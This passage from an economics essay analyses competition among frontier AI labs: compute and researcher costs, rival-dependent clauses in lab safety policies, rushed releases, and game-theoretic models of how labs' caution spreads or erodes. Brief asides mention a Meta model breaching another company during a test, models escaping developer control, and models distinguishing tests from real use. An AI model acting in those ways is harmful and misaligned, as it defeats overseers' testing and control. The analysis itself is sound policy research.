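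*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines a single lab in more detail. It contains no chip prices, but if chip rents were 40 per cent higher, a lab with a fixed budget could rent only 71 per cent as many chips. The paper's formulas imply that a lab with that many chips throughout would have a takeoff period of about 20 months instead of 18. As in Gan's model of the race, the slower pace gives safety researchers more time to learn but lengthens the exposure to danger.

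Whether slowing capability research makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how productive safety research is. In the paper's main case, moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period by about 0.008. The extra time for learning removes 0.010, and the longer exposure adds 0.002. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, learning removes less than 0.006 and exposure adds 0.009, so slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely. The two effects cancel out when safety research is about 16 per cent as productive as in the main case.

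These figures may overstate the benefit of more expensive chips. In the paper, safety knowledge depends on the percentage of compute a lab gives to safety, regardless of the number of chips, so a lab with 29 per cent fewer chips would learn just as much about safety each month. If safety experiments need a certain number of chips, higher rents would slow them too.

### Researchers

Labs have bid hard for researchers. Epoch AI recounts that in late 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered some of the field's top people enormous pay packages. Companies can build more data centres within a few years, but experienced researchers are harder to add. Jensen and colleagues give this as one reason for modelling compute instead of labour.

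Most of the increase in researchers' pay is a transfer, like chip rents. If a researcher moves because her work is worth more at the new lab, the economy gains too.

However, some of employers' losses are not gains to anyone else. A new researcher may spend months learning a lab's code and methods, with help from senior colleagues who could have been doing their own work. If she leaves early, the lab never makes up for that time. Greenwald and Stiglitz mention such losses in a footnote on quit rates. In their model's terms, a lab's quit rate is part of *z* because it depends on what other employers pay.

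Suppose a lab employs 100 researchers and spends $1 million on training each replacement. A rival raises its pay, and the number who quit each year rises from 10 to 15. The first lab now spends an extra $5 million a year on training. The rival saves $3 million, because the five newcomers already have skills that it would otherwise have to teach. The other $2 million paid for knowledge of the first lab's own systems, which is useless elsewhere. Unless the five researchers are together worth at least $2 million a year more to the rival, their moves leave the economy poorer. The rival has no reason to consider this loss, because it compares only its own gains with the pay it offers.

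The first lab could avoid the waste by matching the rival's offer whenever a researcher was worth more where she was. But it may not learn of the offer in time, or may fear that her colleagues will demand the same raise. It can also give her part of her pay in shares that she receives only if she stays for several years. This keeps more researchers from leaving, but it can stop some from moving to a lab where they would be worth more.

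Frequent poaching also gives labs less reason to train people. A lab that expects to lose half its trainees to richer rivals will train fewer people, so the shortage of researchers will last longer. When a safety researcher leaves a university or government institute for a frontier lab, the public may lose work it would have been free to use. But researchers who change labs also spread good methods, including safety methods, so some of the training that one employer loses benefits everyone.

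### Buyers outside AI

Most people who pay higher prices because of AI's growth have never competed with a lab. One of the two types of memory whose prices SemiAnalysis saw rise so much is a low-power kind used in phones. Phone makers also need advanced processors, which come from the same factories as AI chips.

Patel estimates that the world's AI compute triples each year. Better chip technology multiplies it by 1.4, new factories by 1.2, and the shift of factory capacity from other devices to AI by 1.8. By this estimate, AI's share of one of the most advanced production processes will rise from 60 to 86 per cent by the end of 2027. The share left for other products would fall from 40 to 14 per cent, so even if the process's total capacity grew by a fifth, their makers would have less than half as much capacity as before.

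Chips are a difficult case for the argument that high prices soon bring new supply. Patel expects a shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits to limit new factories until at least 2030. He concedes that forecasts of scarcity have a poor record. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet that a group of metals would rise in price over the next decade, and he lost because people found more of them and learned to use less. But Patel thinks chips are harder to replace than metals.

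When higher memory prices make phones more expensive, much of what a family loses goes to the owners of memory companies. As with electricity bills, the gains and losses no longer cancel out if the family has already borrowed all it can.

Sellers with little competition can cause a further loss. According to SemiAnalysis, the makers of AI servers raised their prices in early 2026 by much more than their memory costs had risen, which led some operators to delay or abandon new data centres. Suppose a server costs $300,000 to make and would be worth $350,000 to an operator, but the maker asks $400,000. The operator does not buy it, and the $50,000 of value that the sale would have created is lost. Having fewer servers in operation also keeps chip rents high for everyone else.

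Electricity has been a milder case, since the average rise in American wholesale prices that Kay and colleagues estimated is small compared with the jump in memory prices. Connections to the grid may be scarcer than the electricity itself. Feeley expects that when indebted data-centre companies fail, their valuable remaining assets will be their powered sites and connection rights, rather than their chips. A factory that has to wait for a connection because a data centre was connected first loses output, and no power company earns more from the wait. Households are already connected, but they have a different problem because they cannot put off heating their homes for a year as they can put off replacing a phone.

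## Whether one lab's release makes other labs less careful

There are public records of chip rents and electricity bills, but not of what a lab loses by being careful, so outsiders have to judge from labs' safety policies and from how labs time and test their releases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all written policies under which other companies' models can affect how careful the lab itself must be.

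### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A frontier lab's safety policy lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the safeguards the lab will put in place before it releases a model with those abilities. The "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

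OpenAI reasons that a rival's dangerous release would raise the risk to the world and reduce how much OpenAI's own safeguards could prevent. In its announcement, OpenAI shortened the clause to "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line.

The condition about overall risk is harder to meet than the promise to keep stricter safeguards than the rival. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting dangerous help from the rival's model and a 5 per cent chance of getting it from OpenAI's. If the two chances are independent, an attacker who tries both models succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI could relax its safeguards until the chance of getting help from its model was 40 per cent and still be stricter than the rival, but the attacker's overall chance would rise to 70 per cent. Relaxing them would be harmless only if everyone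 who got help from OpenAI's model could have got it from the rival's.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. In the 14 May 2025 version, Anthropic promised to "pause training" of stronger models if it did not yet have the security they required. A footnote already allowed an exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

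On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy in anticipation of careless rivals, not in response to a particular launch.

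Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay its own highly capable models until its safeguards are at least as strong. Neither promise applies if a careless rival catches up. In both situations, waiting is likely to lose Anthropic few customers, because it has a clear lead or its rivals are being careful too.

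Anthropic (2026) gave competition as one of several reasons when it announced the change. It also said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards alone. Anthropic put more weight on competition in its remarks to the press. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

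Such statements are better evidence of how Anthropic explains its decisions than of why it made them, because a company that wants looser rules for any reason can point to its competitors. Anthropic has also loosened a rule without mentioning competitors. In May 2025, when it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the matching security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on stealing a model. It said the threats in question did not require such protection. The loss of the pause commitment has not stopped Anthropic from pausing. It clarified in April 2026 that it might still pause in cases the policy did not cover, and in November Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks.

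Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when deciding on each release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025) states that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". The 2026 version, published on 17 April, keeps that reasoning almost word for word. Both versions also let the company accept the same level of security that others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind justifies this by arguing that some measures protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

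In both versions, rivals' safeguards count towards a release decision when the danger is misuse, but they are not among the considerations for releasing models that could speed up AI research and become harder to control. This difference makes sense. A careless rival makes Google's refusals less useful, because a terrorist refused by one model can try another. But a model that escapes its developer's control adds a danger of its own, however many careless models already exist.

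Meta has made its policy less dependent on rivals in one respect. Its February 2025 policy (Meta, 2025) covered only harms that nobody could bring about "with existing tools and resources", and committed Meta to stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. Read literally, this meant that a rival's dangerous model could count as an existing tool, and Meta's model would then no longer be unique. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that policy in April 2026, compares the harm with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". It requires safeguards if a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, even if other models could too.

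The same revision replaced the heading "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations", under which work may continue only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new policy "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said that safety must scale with the technology. Meta still compares each model with similar ones from other companies when deciding which tests and safeguards are suitable.

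### Faster releases after a rival's launch

A clause that permits less caution does not show that a lab has become less careful. The clearest report of a lab changing its reviews after a rival's launch concerns Google. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Google declared a "Code Red" within weeks. In January 2023, Nico Grant reported in the New York Times that Google had created a "green lane" to speed up approval by the employees who check whether its technology is fair and ethical. Grant also reported that, according to a company presentation, Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public that March.

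The timing and the presentation make it hard to doubt that ChatGPT led Google to hurry, but how much safety was lost is less clear. A faster review might have skipped useful checks, or it might have cut weeks of waiting after the paperwork was finished. The risks were also mostly everyday ones, such as false or offensive answers, and Google might have been slower to relax its checks on a model that could help someone make a weapon.

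In a later case, OpenAI released a model soon after a competitor did, but on a schedule it had already set. The timing is therefore not evidence of a rushed response. On 17 January 2025 Altman thanked outside safety researchers for testing the model, o3-mini, and announced that it would ship in about two weeks. On 20 January the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one at reasoning. About a week later Altman wrote on the social network X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", and on 31 January the company released o3-mini. His post is evidence that OpenAI meant to hurry, though not that it cut any test of o3-mini.

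OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-5.2, which followed Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also do not show how careful the company was about safety. Outside customers tried the model before its release, but they would mostly have learned whether it was useful to them, not how thoroughly OpenAI had checked it for dangerous abilities.

There is also evidence of a longer trend. In April 2025, The Decoder cited recent reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. Many rivals launched strong models in those two years, so competition is an obvious possible cause. OpenAI, however, said it changed its tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it was releasing them more often. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to check them.

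Shorter reviews would matter less if each new model differed less from the last. A lab that used to test one model a year for 24 weeks might now test six models for four weeks each. Its total testing time would be the same, and later tests could build on earlier ones. But problems that take a long time to appear would be harder to find in four weeks, and competition may be part of why the lab releases six models instead of one. Review length alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the lab became less careful.

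### Caution that spread between labs

Labs also copy one another's precautions. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and says it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months". Google DeepMind took about eight months; *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates its first version to May 2024. In 2025 alone, 12 companies published or updated such policies, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

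Some of this copying is documented. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced two kinds of internal report, one on what a model can do and one on whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI adopted both in April 2025 and acknowledged in a footnote to its framework that they parallel Anthropic's. In another footnote, it credited Meta's policy for some of the criteria it uses to choose which dangers to track. OpenAI changed the criteria it borrowed by excluding frontier AI from the existing tools used for comparison. Meta made much the same change to its own criteria a year later.

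A footnote like this is better evidence of influence than two similar dates, because the borrowing lab names its source. But adopting a report's format is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a product. These policies also commonly include clauses that let a company relax its safeguards, so a lab that imitates another's policy may copy both its precautions and its exceptions.

Anthropic's policy says that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to do so. It does not promise to delay a release in the meantime. Anthropic also expects that in many cases it will not know enough about competitors to tell whether its commitments about them apply.

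Restricting who can use a model is a more expensive precaution, because it turns away customers. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lists limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard, and in its 2026 framework Meta considers giving security firms and major software providers special access to models with strong hacking skills.

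Moonshot, a Chinese lab, accepted a weaker model to limit misuse when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model scored 33 per cent, so the new one is still far better at hacking, and the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

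Removing the material is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, at least for a model that anyone can download. Users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, but they would have to supply missing knowledge themselves. Moonshot removed the material even though it was competing with labs that had stronger models, which counts against the view that competition always makes labs less careful. This does not show that other labs' restrictions influenced Moonshot, which may simply have feared being blamed for an attack.

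Meta's response to other labs' pauses was mixed. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in September 2026 that the company had "not yet had to pause" work over safety, and contrasted this with other leading labs. Wang added that Meta had "meaningfully increased" its spending on safety and alignment. Meta had a reason to do so regardless of its rivals, because one of its own models had breached another company during a test.

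### Imitation or a common cause

Labs can become more or less careful at the same time without influencing one another. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic had activated its own safeguards against such weapons in May 2025, and it counts similar filters at other companies as a success for its policy. The other companies may have added filters partly because their own models had learned more biology and partly because Anthropic had shown that filters were practical.

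The spread of safety policies has common causes too. Meta wrote its first framework in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google DeepMind published its first framework the same month. Since then, California, New York and the EU have begun to require such documents. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* finds that the companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for these laws. Anthropic's example may therefore have influenced some companies through these laws. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to explain how its practices meet the new requirements in California and the EU.

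Economists know this difficulty as the reflection problem, a name that Charles Manski gave it in 1993. A simple model shows why it is hard to solve. Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the changes, in weeks, in how long two labs test their models:

*T*₁ = *bT*₂ + *f*₁

*T*₂ = *bT*₁ + *f*₂

Here *f* is the change in testing time a lab would make for its own reasons, such as a new testing method or impatient customers, and *b* is the fraction of the other lab's change that it copies. If *f* is the same for both labs, each changes its testing time by *f*/(1 − *b*). A drop of three weeks at both labs could mean that each had reason to cut three weeks and neither copied the other, or that each had reason to cut only a week and a half and copied half of the other's cut.

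| What happens | No copying (*b* = 0) | Each copies half (*b* = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs have the same reason to cut testing | Both cut 3 weeks (*f* = −3) | Both cut 3 weeks (*f* = −1.5) |
| Only the first lab has a reason, worth 3 weeks | First cuts 3, second cuts 0 | First cuts 4, second cuts 2 |

The top row is the same in both columns, so researchers cannot infer *b* from seeing labs move together. In the bottom row, the first lab cuts four weeks in the right-hand column instead of three, because it reacts to the second lab's reaction. To measure imitation, researchers therefore need events that give one lab a reason to change its plans without directly affecting the others.

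An ordinary launch is poor evidence of whether one lab's release makes others less careful. If customers suddenly want programming tools, two labs may both hurry to supply them, and the one that finishes second will seem to be reacting to the first. A launch delayed by a data centre fire would be better evidence. If other labs then took longer over their tests, the reason would be unlikely to be news about safety or demand that had reached all the labs.

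Comparing labs that sell different products could also help identify the cause. A new AI model for programming threatens labs that sell programming tools more than those that sell video tools. If only the threatened labs shorten their tests, competition is the more likely cause. If every lab does so in the same month, a new testing method is a more plausible cause.

Researchers would also need to know what each lab had planned before its rival released a model. A lab could give an outside auditor its test plan and intended release date as soon as it finished training a model. If a rival then released one, the auditor could see whether the lab dropped tests, overruled a reviewer or only worked weekends. These records might be kept as part of the audits in the White House accord. The records should cover staff hours and the tests as well as calendar time, because automation can let labs do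 more testing in fewer weeks.

Labs already publish some of this information. Meta has committed to report the "time and resources spent" on its evaluations, and Anthropic plans to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Such reports describe the tests a lab ran, and would be more useful here if they also listed the tests it had planned and cancelled.

Bengio and colleagues warn that most measures to manage AI's risks are still voluntary, and that evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Testing has also become less reliable because models can more often distinguish tests from real use, so a lab could test for as long as before and learn less. Even with good records, a few unusual releases could distort any estimate of *b* because there are so few frontier labs.

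Researchers will face the same difficulty when they interpret rivals' responses to Anthropic's delay. If rivals hurry to win customers while Anthropic waits, shared concern about safety is unlikely to be the reason. If they slow down too, the cause will be harder to identify, because the security and alignment problems that Amodei cited could worry other labs just as much.

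## Whether the welfare argument still holds when the effect runs through norms

Even if one lab's release makes other labs less careful, Greenwald and Stiglitz's conclusion may not apply, because they wrote about prices and nobody buys or sells a safety norm. People also use "a change in norms" for three different things that can follow a launch: labs that wait may lose more sales; staff, customers and officials may expect less caution from every lab; and each lab may come to believe that its rivals will hurry.

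### Lost sales

When Lab A launches early and its rivals lose customers, most of what the rivals lose is Lab A's gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that Lab A skips six weeks of tests. It takes $8 million of profit from its rivals, and customers gain $5 million from having a better model sooner. The rivals then cut their own tests to win customers back. Together, these cuts in testing raise the expected harm to the public by $9 million, for example by adding a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would cost $9 trillion.

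| Who | If expected harm rises by $9 million | If it rises by only $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | +$8 million | +$8 million |
| Rivals | −$8 million | −$8 million |
| Customers | +$5 million | +$5 million |
| People at risk | −$9 million | −$3 million |
| Total | −$4 million | +$2 million |

The $8 million has no effect on either total, and the launches differ only in how much harm they do. A regulator would block both launches if it listened only to the rivals, and allow both if it listened only to Lab A and its customers.

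The $8 million does help explain why Lab A launches early. Gan calls this motive "business stealing". Lab A gains the same amount in both columns, so it has little reason to find out which one describes its launch.

But labs spend real resources to win sales, so lost sales are not purely a transfer. If Lab A spends $3 million on overtime and advertising just to attract its rivals' customers, the totals fall to −$7 million and −$1 million, and even the safer launch leaves people worse off overall. The table also leaves out what the rivals save by testing less. If they save $2 million in staff time and chips, the table's −$4 million becomes −$2 million.

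### A lower shared standard

A norm can also change without any customer switching labs. Suppose staff used to threaten to resign, and officials to ask questions, when a lab tested a new model for less than ten weeks. Several labs then release models after nine weeks of testing without getting into trouble, and people come to see nine weeks as normal.

In Greenwald and Stiglitz's model, this standard belongs in *z*, alongside pollution. Each household takes it as given, and a lower standard exposes households to more risk even if every price stays the same. It belongs there even though the labs' decisions produce it, because *z* can include things that the market determines.

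When chip rents rise, gains and losses cancel because the hours that labs rent are the same hours that owners rent out. A norm has no such matching quantity, so the gains and losses from changing it need not cancel. If the lost week of tests saves each of four labs $10 million and adds $100 million to expected harm, the labs gain $40 million and the public loses $100 million. In the formula Π − *B*, that is 40 − 100, or a net loss of $60 million, which no seller receives as income.

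The ordinary theory of technological externalities is enough to make the case for intervention here. The harm is still the hazard externality, but it passes through other labs' decisions. When Lab A's release lowers the standard, Lab B tests less and the public bears more risk.

How much harm Lab A does in this way depends on whether Lab B already pays for the harm it causes. Suppose Lab B's last week of tests costs $10 million and prevents $10 million of harm, all of which Lab B would have to pay for. If Lab A's example leads Lab B to drop that week, Lab B saves $10 million on tests and pays $10 million more in compensation, so nobody is worse off. If the week also prevents $40 million of harm that Lab B would not have to pay for, dropping it still makes no difference to Lab B, but the public loses $40 million.

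Lab A's influence therefore reduces welfare because Lab B was already ignoring part of the harm. Price effects can reduce welfare for the same reason. Greenwald and Stiglitz illustrate this with an economy where an existing tax leads people to buy too little of one good. A small tax on a substitute leads them to buy more of that good, which raises welfare. Similarly, if labs already test too little, anything that leads them to test less does harm, even if each lab barely notices the change.

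### When customers cannot see caution

Greenwald and Stiglitz's theory does add to the argument when customers cannot tell which labs are careful. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes markets in which buyers judge each item by the average quality. The reward for good quality then goes mainly to sellers as a group, so each seller has a reason to sell lower quality.

In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at a price *p* of up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth only three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. At higher prices every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so no car sells at any price.

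AI labs are unlikely to lose their whole market in this way, but hidden quality can still make them less careful. Suppose five labs of equal size sell similar subscriptions to businesses. A business would pay $120 a month for a thoroughly tested model and $70 for a poorly tested one, which makes more costly mistakes. Thorough testing costs a lab $20 per subscription. Customers cannot tell how well a model was tested, so they pay every lab the average value.

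If all five labs test thoroughly, the price is $120 and each keeps $100 after paying for tests. If one lab stops testing, the price falls to $110. That lab keeps all $110, $10 more than before, while the other four keep only $90 each. Each of those four can then gain $10 by stopping too. Once all five have stopped, the price is $70 and every lab is $30 worse off than when they all tested.

If customers could see the tests, a lab that spent $20 on them could charge $50 more, so all five would test. Because customers cannot see them, careful labs earn too little from testing, and one careless release lowers the price every lab can charge. Average caution is a *z*-variable here, like the average quality of the checkers in the earlier labour-market example. Similarly, if one lab's model accidentally leaks its customers' data, businesses that cannot tell labs apart will pay all of them less.

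Real customers have trouble seeing how careful a lab is. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, labs do not yet keep the accounts needed to audit safety spending. Even the paper's estimate of safety's share of Anthropic's research compute relies on best-effort labels. If a lab can only estimate how much it spends on safety, its customers are unlikely to know the amount.

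However, customers know which lab they are buying from. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that reduce this problem, and notes that a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying less in future. A business that gets bad answers from one lab's model can switch to another's. This works well for mistakes that customers notice, but a lab cannot build a record of preventing a kind of disaster that has never happened. Akerlof also warned that such institutions can concentrate power. If customers trusted only a few famous labs, new ones would find it harder to compete.

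A careful lab might instead buy a certificate to distinguish itself. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that costly signals like this can also create externalities. Suppose five labs have caution scores of 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and the top three have certificates. The certified labs average 77 and the others 30. The lab with a score of 60 lowers both averages by holding a certificate. If it gave up the certificate, they would rise to 85 and 40, although no lab had become more careful. Greenwald and Stiglitz find that if a signal leaves overall quality unchanged and does not help match sellers to the right buyers, a small tax that reduces its use is beneficial. Certificates that make labs more careful could still be worth their cost.

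The argument from average quality is much stronger for everyday errors than for catastrophes, because it depends on customers caring about the harm. A business will pay for a model that does not embarrass it, but it will not pay much for a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. The hazard externality would therefore remain even if every customer could see every test result.

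Competition can even make firms more careful about everyday errors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies pay for these mistakes. An agency that makes fewer of them has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals (business stealing), so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit.

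The supplier of the AI model, however, may invest too little, because it receives only part of the value that its safety work creates for the agencies. Tsoy's model does not cover catastrophes, but its results suggest that the effect of competition depends on who bears the harm from a mistake. A lab that bears little of the harm it causes has much less reason to be careful than a travel agency that loses customers over bad advice.

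### Expectations about rivals

A release can also change other labs' plans by convincing them that their rivals will hurry. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) studies similar problems in economies where firms produce little because other firms produce little. It distinguishes spillovers, meaning externalities, from strategic complements. Actions are strategic complements when one player doing more gives another a reason to do more too. Smoke from a workshop is a spillover on a nearby laundry, but it doesn't give the laundry a reason to produce smoke itself.

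Suppose two labs each choose between 12 and 4 weeks of testing. The table shows one lab's profit in millions of dollars, and the rival's profits follow the same pattern.

| | Rival tests for 12 weeks | Rival tests for 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests for 12 weeks | 10 | 2 |
| Lab tests for 4 weeks | 8 | 6 |

If the rival tests for 12 weeks, the lab does better by testing for 12 weeks too, perhaps because customers come to trust the whole industry. If the rival tests for only 4 weeks, the lab does better by also testing for 4. This gives two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice. Both labs prefer the one with longer tests.

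Which equilibrium the labs reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If a lab thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will take 12 weeks, it expects to earn $7.6 million by taking 12 weeks and $7.4 million by taking 4. If its estimate falls to 60 per cent, the figures are $6.8 million and $7.2 million, so it takes 4. One rushed release could lower its estimate that much. If both labs take 4 weeks, each earns $6 million instead of $10 million, and the $8 million they lose between them goes to nobody else.

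This is a coordination failure, because both labs could gain by changing together but neither can gain by changing alone. If a lab could earn $12 million, rather than $8 million, by hurrying while its rival took 12 weeks, it would hurry whatever it expected its rival to do, and reassurance would not help. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic offered to slow down together, which fits the $8 million version of the game, but such offers are easy to make.

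Cooper and John prove that strategic complements are necessary but not sufficient for several equilibria of this kind to exist. A player must also match others' changes at least one for one over some range. In the earlier example, each lab copied only half of the other's change in testing time, so there was one equilibrium, but copying still doubled the total cut.

Greenwald and Stiglitz note that price responses normally dampen a disturbance, while effects through *z* may reinforce it. For example, rents rise when Lab A rents more chips, so its rivals rent fewer, but if Lab A drops tests, its rivals may drop theirs too. Cooper and John call this reinforcement a multiplier.

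If each lab benefits from the others' caution, all of them prefer the equilibrium with the most caution. Even that equilibrium has less caution than would be best for the labs jointly, because each lab stops testing when further tests no longer benefit it, although they would still benefit the others. The public has an additional interest in more tests.

In a 1983 model by the economist Bryant, which Cooper and John discuss, everyone's output depends on the smallest contribution, so nobody gains by contributing more than the person who contributes least. The group can therefore settle at almost any level of contribution. The risk of misuse can work in the same way. If attackers always find the least protected AI model, a lab that adds safeguards beyond that model's level prevents few attacks. Labs may then all match one another at a low, middling or high level of safeguards. This argument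 does not cover the danger that an AI model escapes its developer's control, which each lab can reduce on its own.

Labs' caution may not be a strategic complement. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals become more likely to win the prize. They then have more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down too. But with three or more labs, each extra month of lead also adds more to the rivals' chances than before, which gives them a reason to speed up.

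Gan's formula implies that when one lab slows down slightly in an equal race among *N* labs, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is more than (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) of the industry's value. With three labs that fraction is one-half, the share Gan assumes, so rivals do not react. With four labs it is two-thirds, so a prize worth half the industry would make them speed up. One lab's example may therefore have no effect on its rivals' speed, or may even increase it.

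Some experimental evidence suggests that people copy a rival's risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game framed as an AI race. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps, and earn a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied.

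Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, with odds roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher in the fullest statistical models. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. Both findings come from an exploratory analysis, conducted after the data had failed to support the hypotheses registered in advance. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment does not show how people treat dangers to the public. The results are modest evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices, and weaker evidence of how a company's board would behave.

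In Fudenberg and Koh's model, either racing or pacing can last at moderate levels of risk, which suggests that better safety research alone would not ensure pacing. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard rises in proportion to how far the leading firm is ahead of the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, and two firms that expect each other to race may keep racing.

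### Testing the 1986 assumptions

Frontier labs strain each of Greenwald and Stiglitz's assumptions, but with different consequences for lost sales, shared standards and expectations.

Labs are too few and too large to take prices as given, so they charge more than their services cost to supply and lose that margin when they lose a sale. Suppose a customer pays Lab B $20 for a service that costs $5 to supply. If she switches to a similar service from Lab A, Lab A gains the $15 margin that Lab B loses. But if a scandal makes her give up on AI altogether, Lab B loses the $15 and no other lab gains it.

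Hidden quality is less of a problem when there are few labs. In the subscription example, a lab that stops testing saves $20 and lowers the common price by $50 divided by the number of labs. With five labs, it loses $10 and still comes out $10 ahead. With two, it would lose $25, so it would keep testing. Among thousands of sellers, one that stopped testing would hardly affect the price and would keep nearly all of the $20.

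The argument about expectations requires that firms not be price-takers. Cooper and John assume players who are large enough to affect one another and who choose with the others' actions in mind. They add that firms cannot get stuck at low output for lack of demand if they can sell as much as they like at a given price. By contrast, the harm from a lower shared standard does not depend on the number or size of the labs, because the public bears the risk in any case when labs cut their tests.

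Greenwald and Stiglitz write that their approach does not apply directly when markets fail to clear, as with unemployment. A norm is not traded, so it has no market that could fail to clear, but shortages in other markets affect the cost of caution. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chip-hours for tests at a fixed $2.00 each, while a customer who values them at $3.00 each waits in a queue. The tests cost the lab $200,000 but deprive the customer of chip-hours worth $300,000. The lab's accounts therefore understate what society gives up for the tests, so a fall in caution during a shortage may do less net damage than it appears to.

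The assumption that changes are small and smooth is a bigger problem. It fits reasonably well when a standard slips by a few days each year. But expectations can change suddenly, as in the game where both labs switch from 12 weeks of tests to 4. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledge that external effects can create such jumps but set them aside.

Their test can then miss the problem. Suppose both labs in the game take 4 weeks and a government offers each $1 million to take 12. A lab's profit would fall from $6 million to $2 million if it switched alone, so neither would switch. A small tax on hurried releases would not change their choices either. The test therefore detects no inefficiency, although each lab would gain $4 million if both switched.

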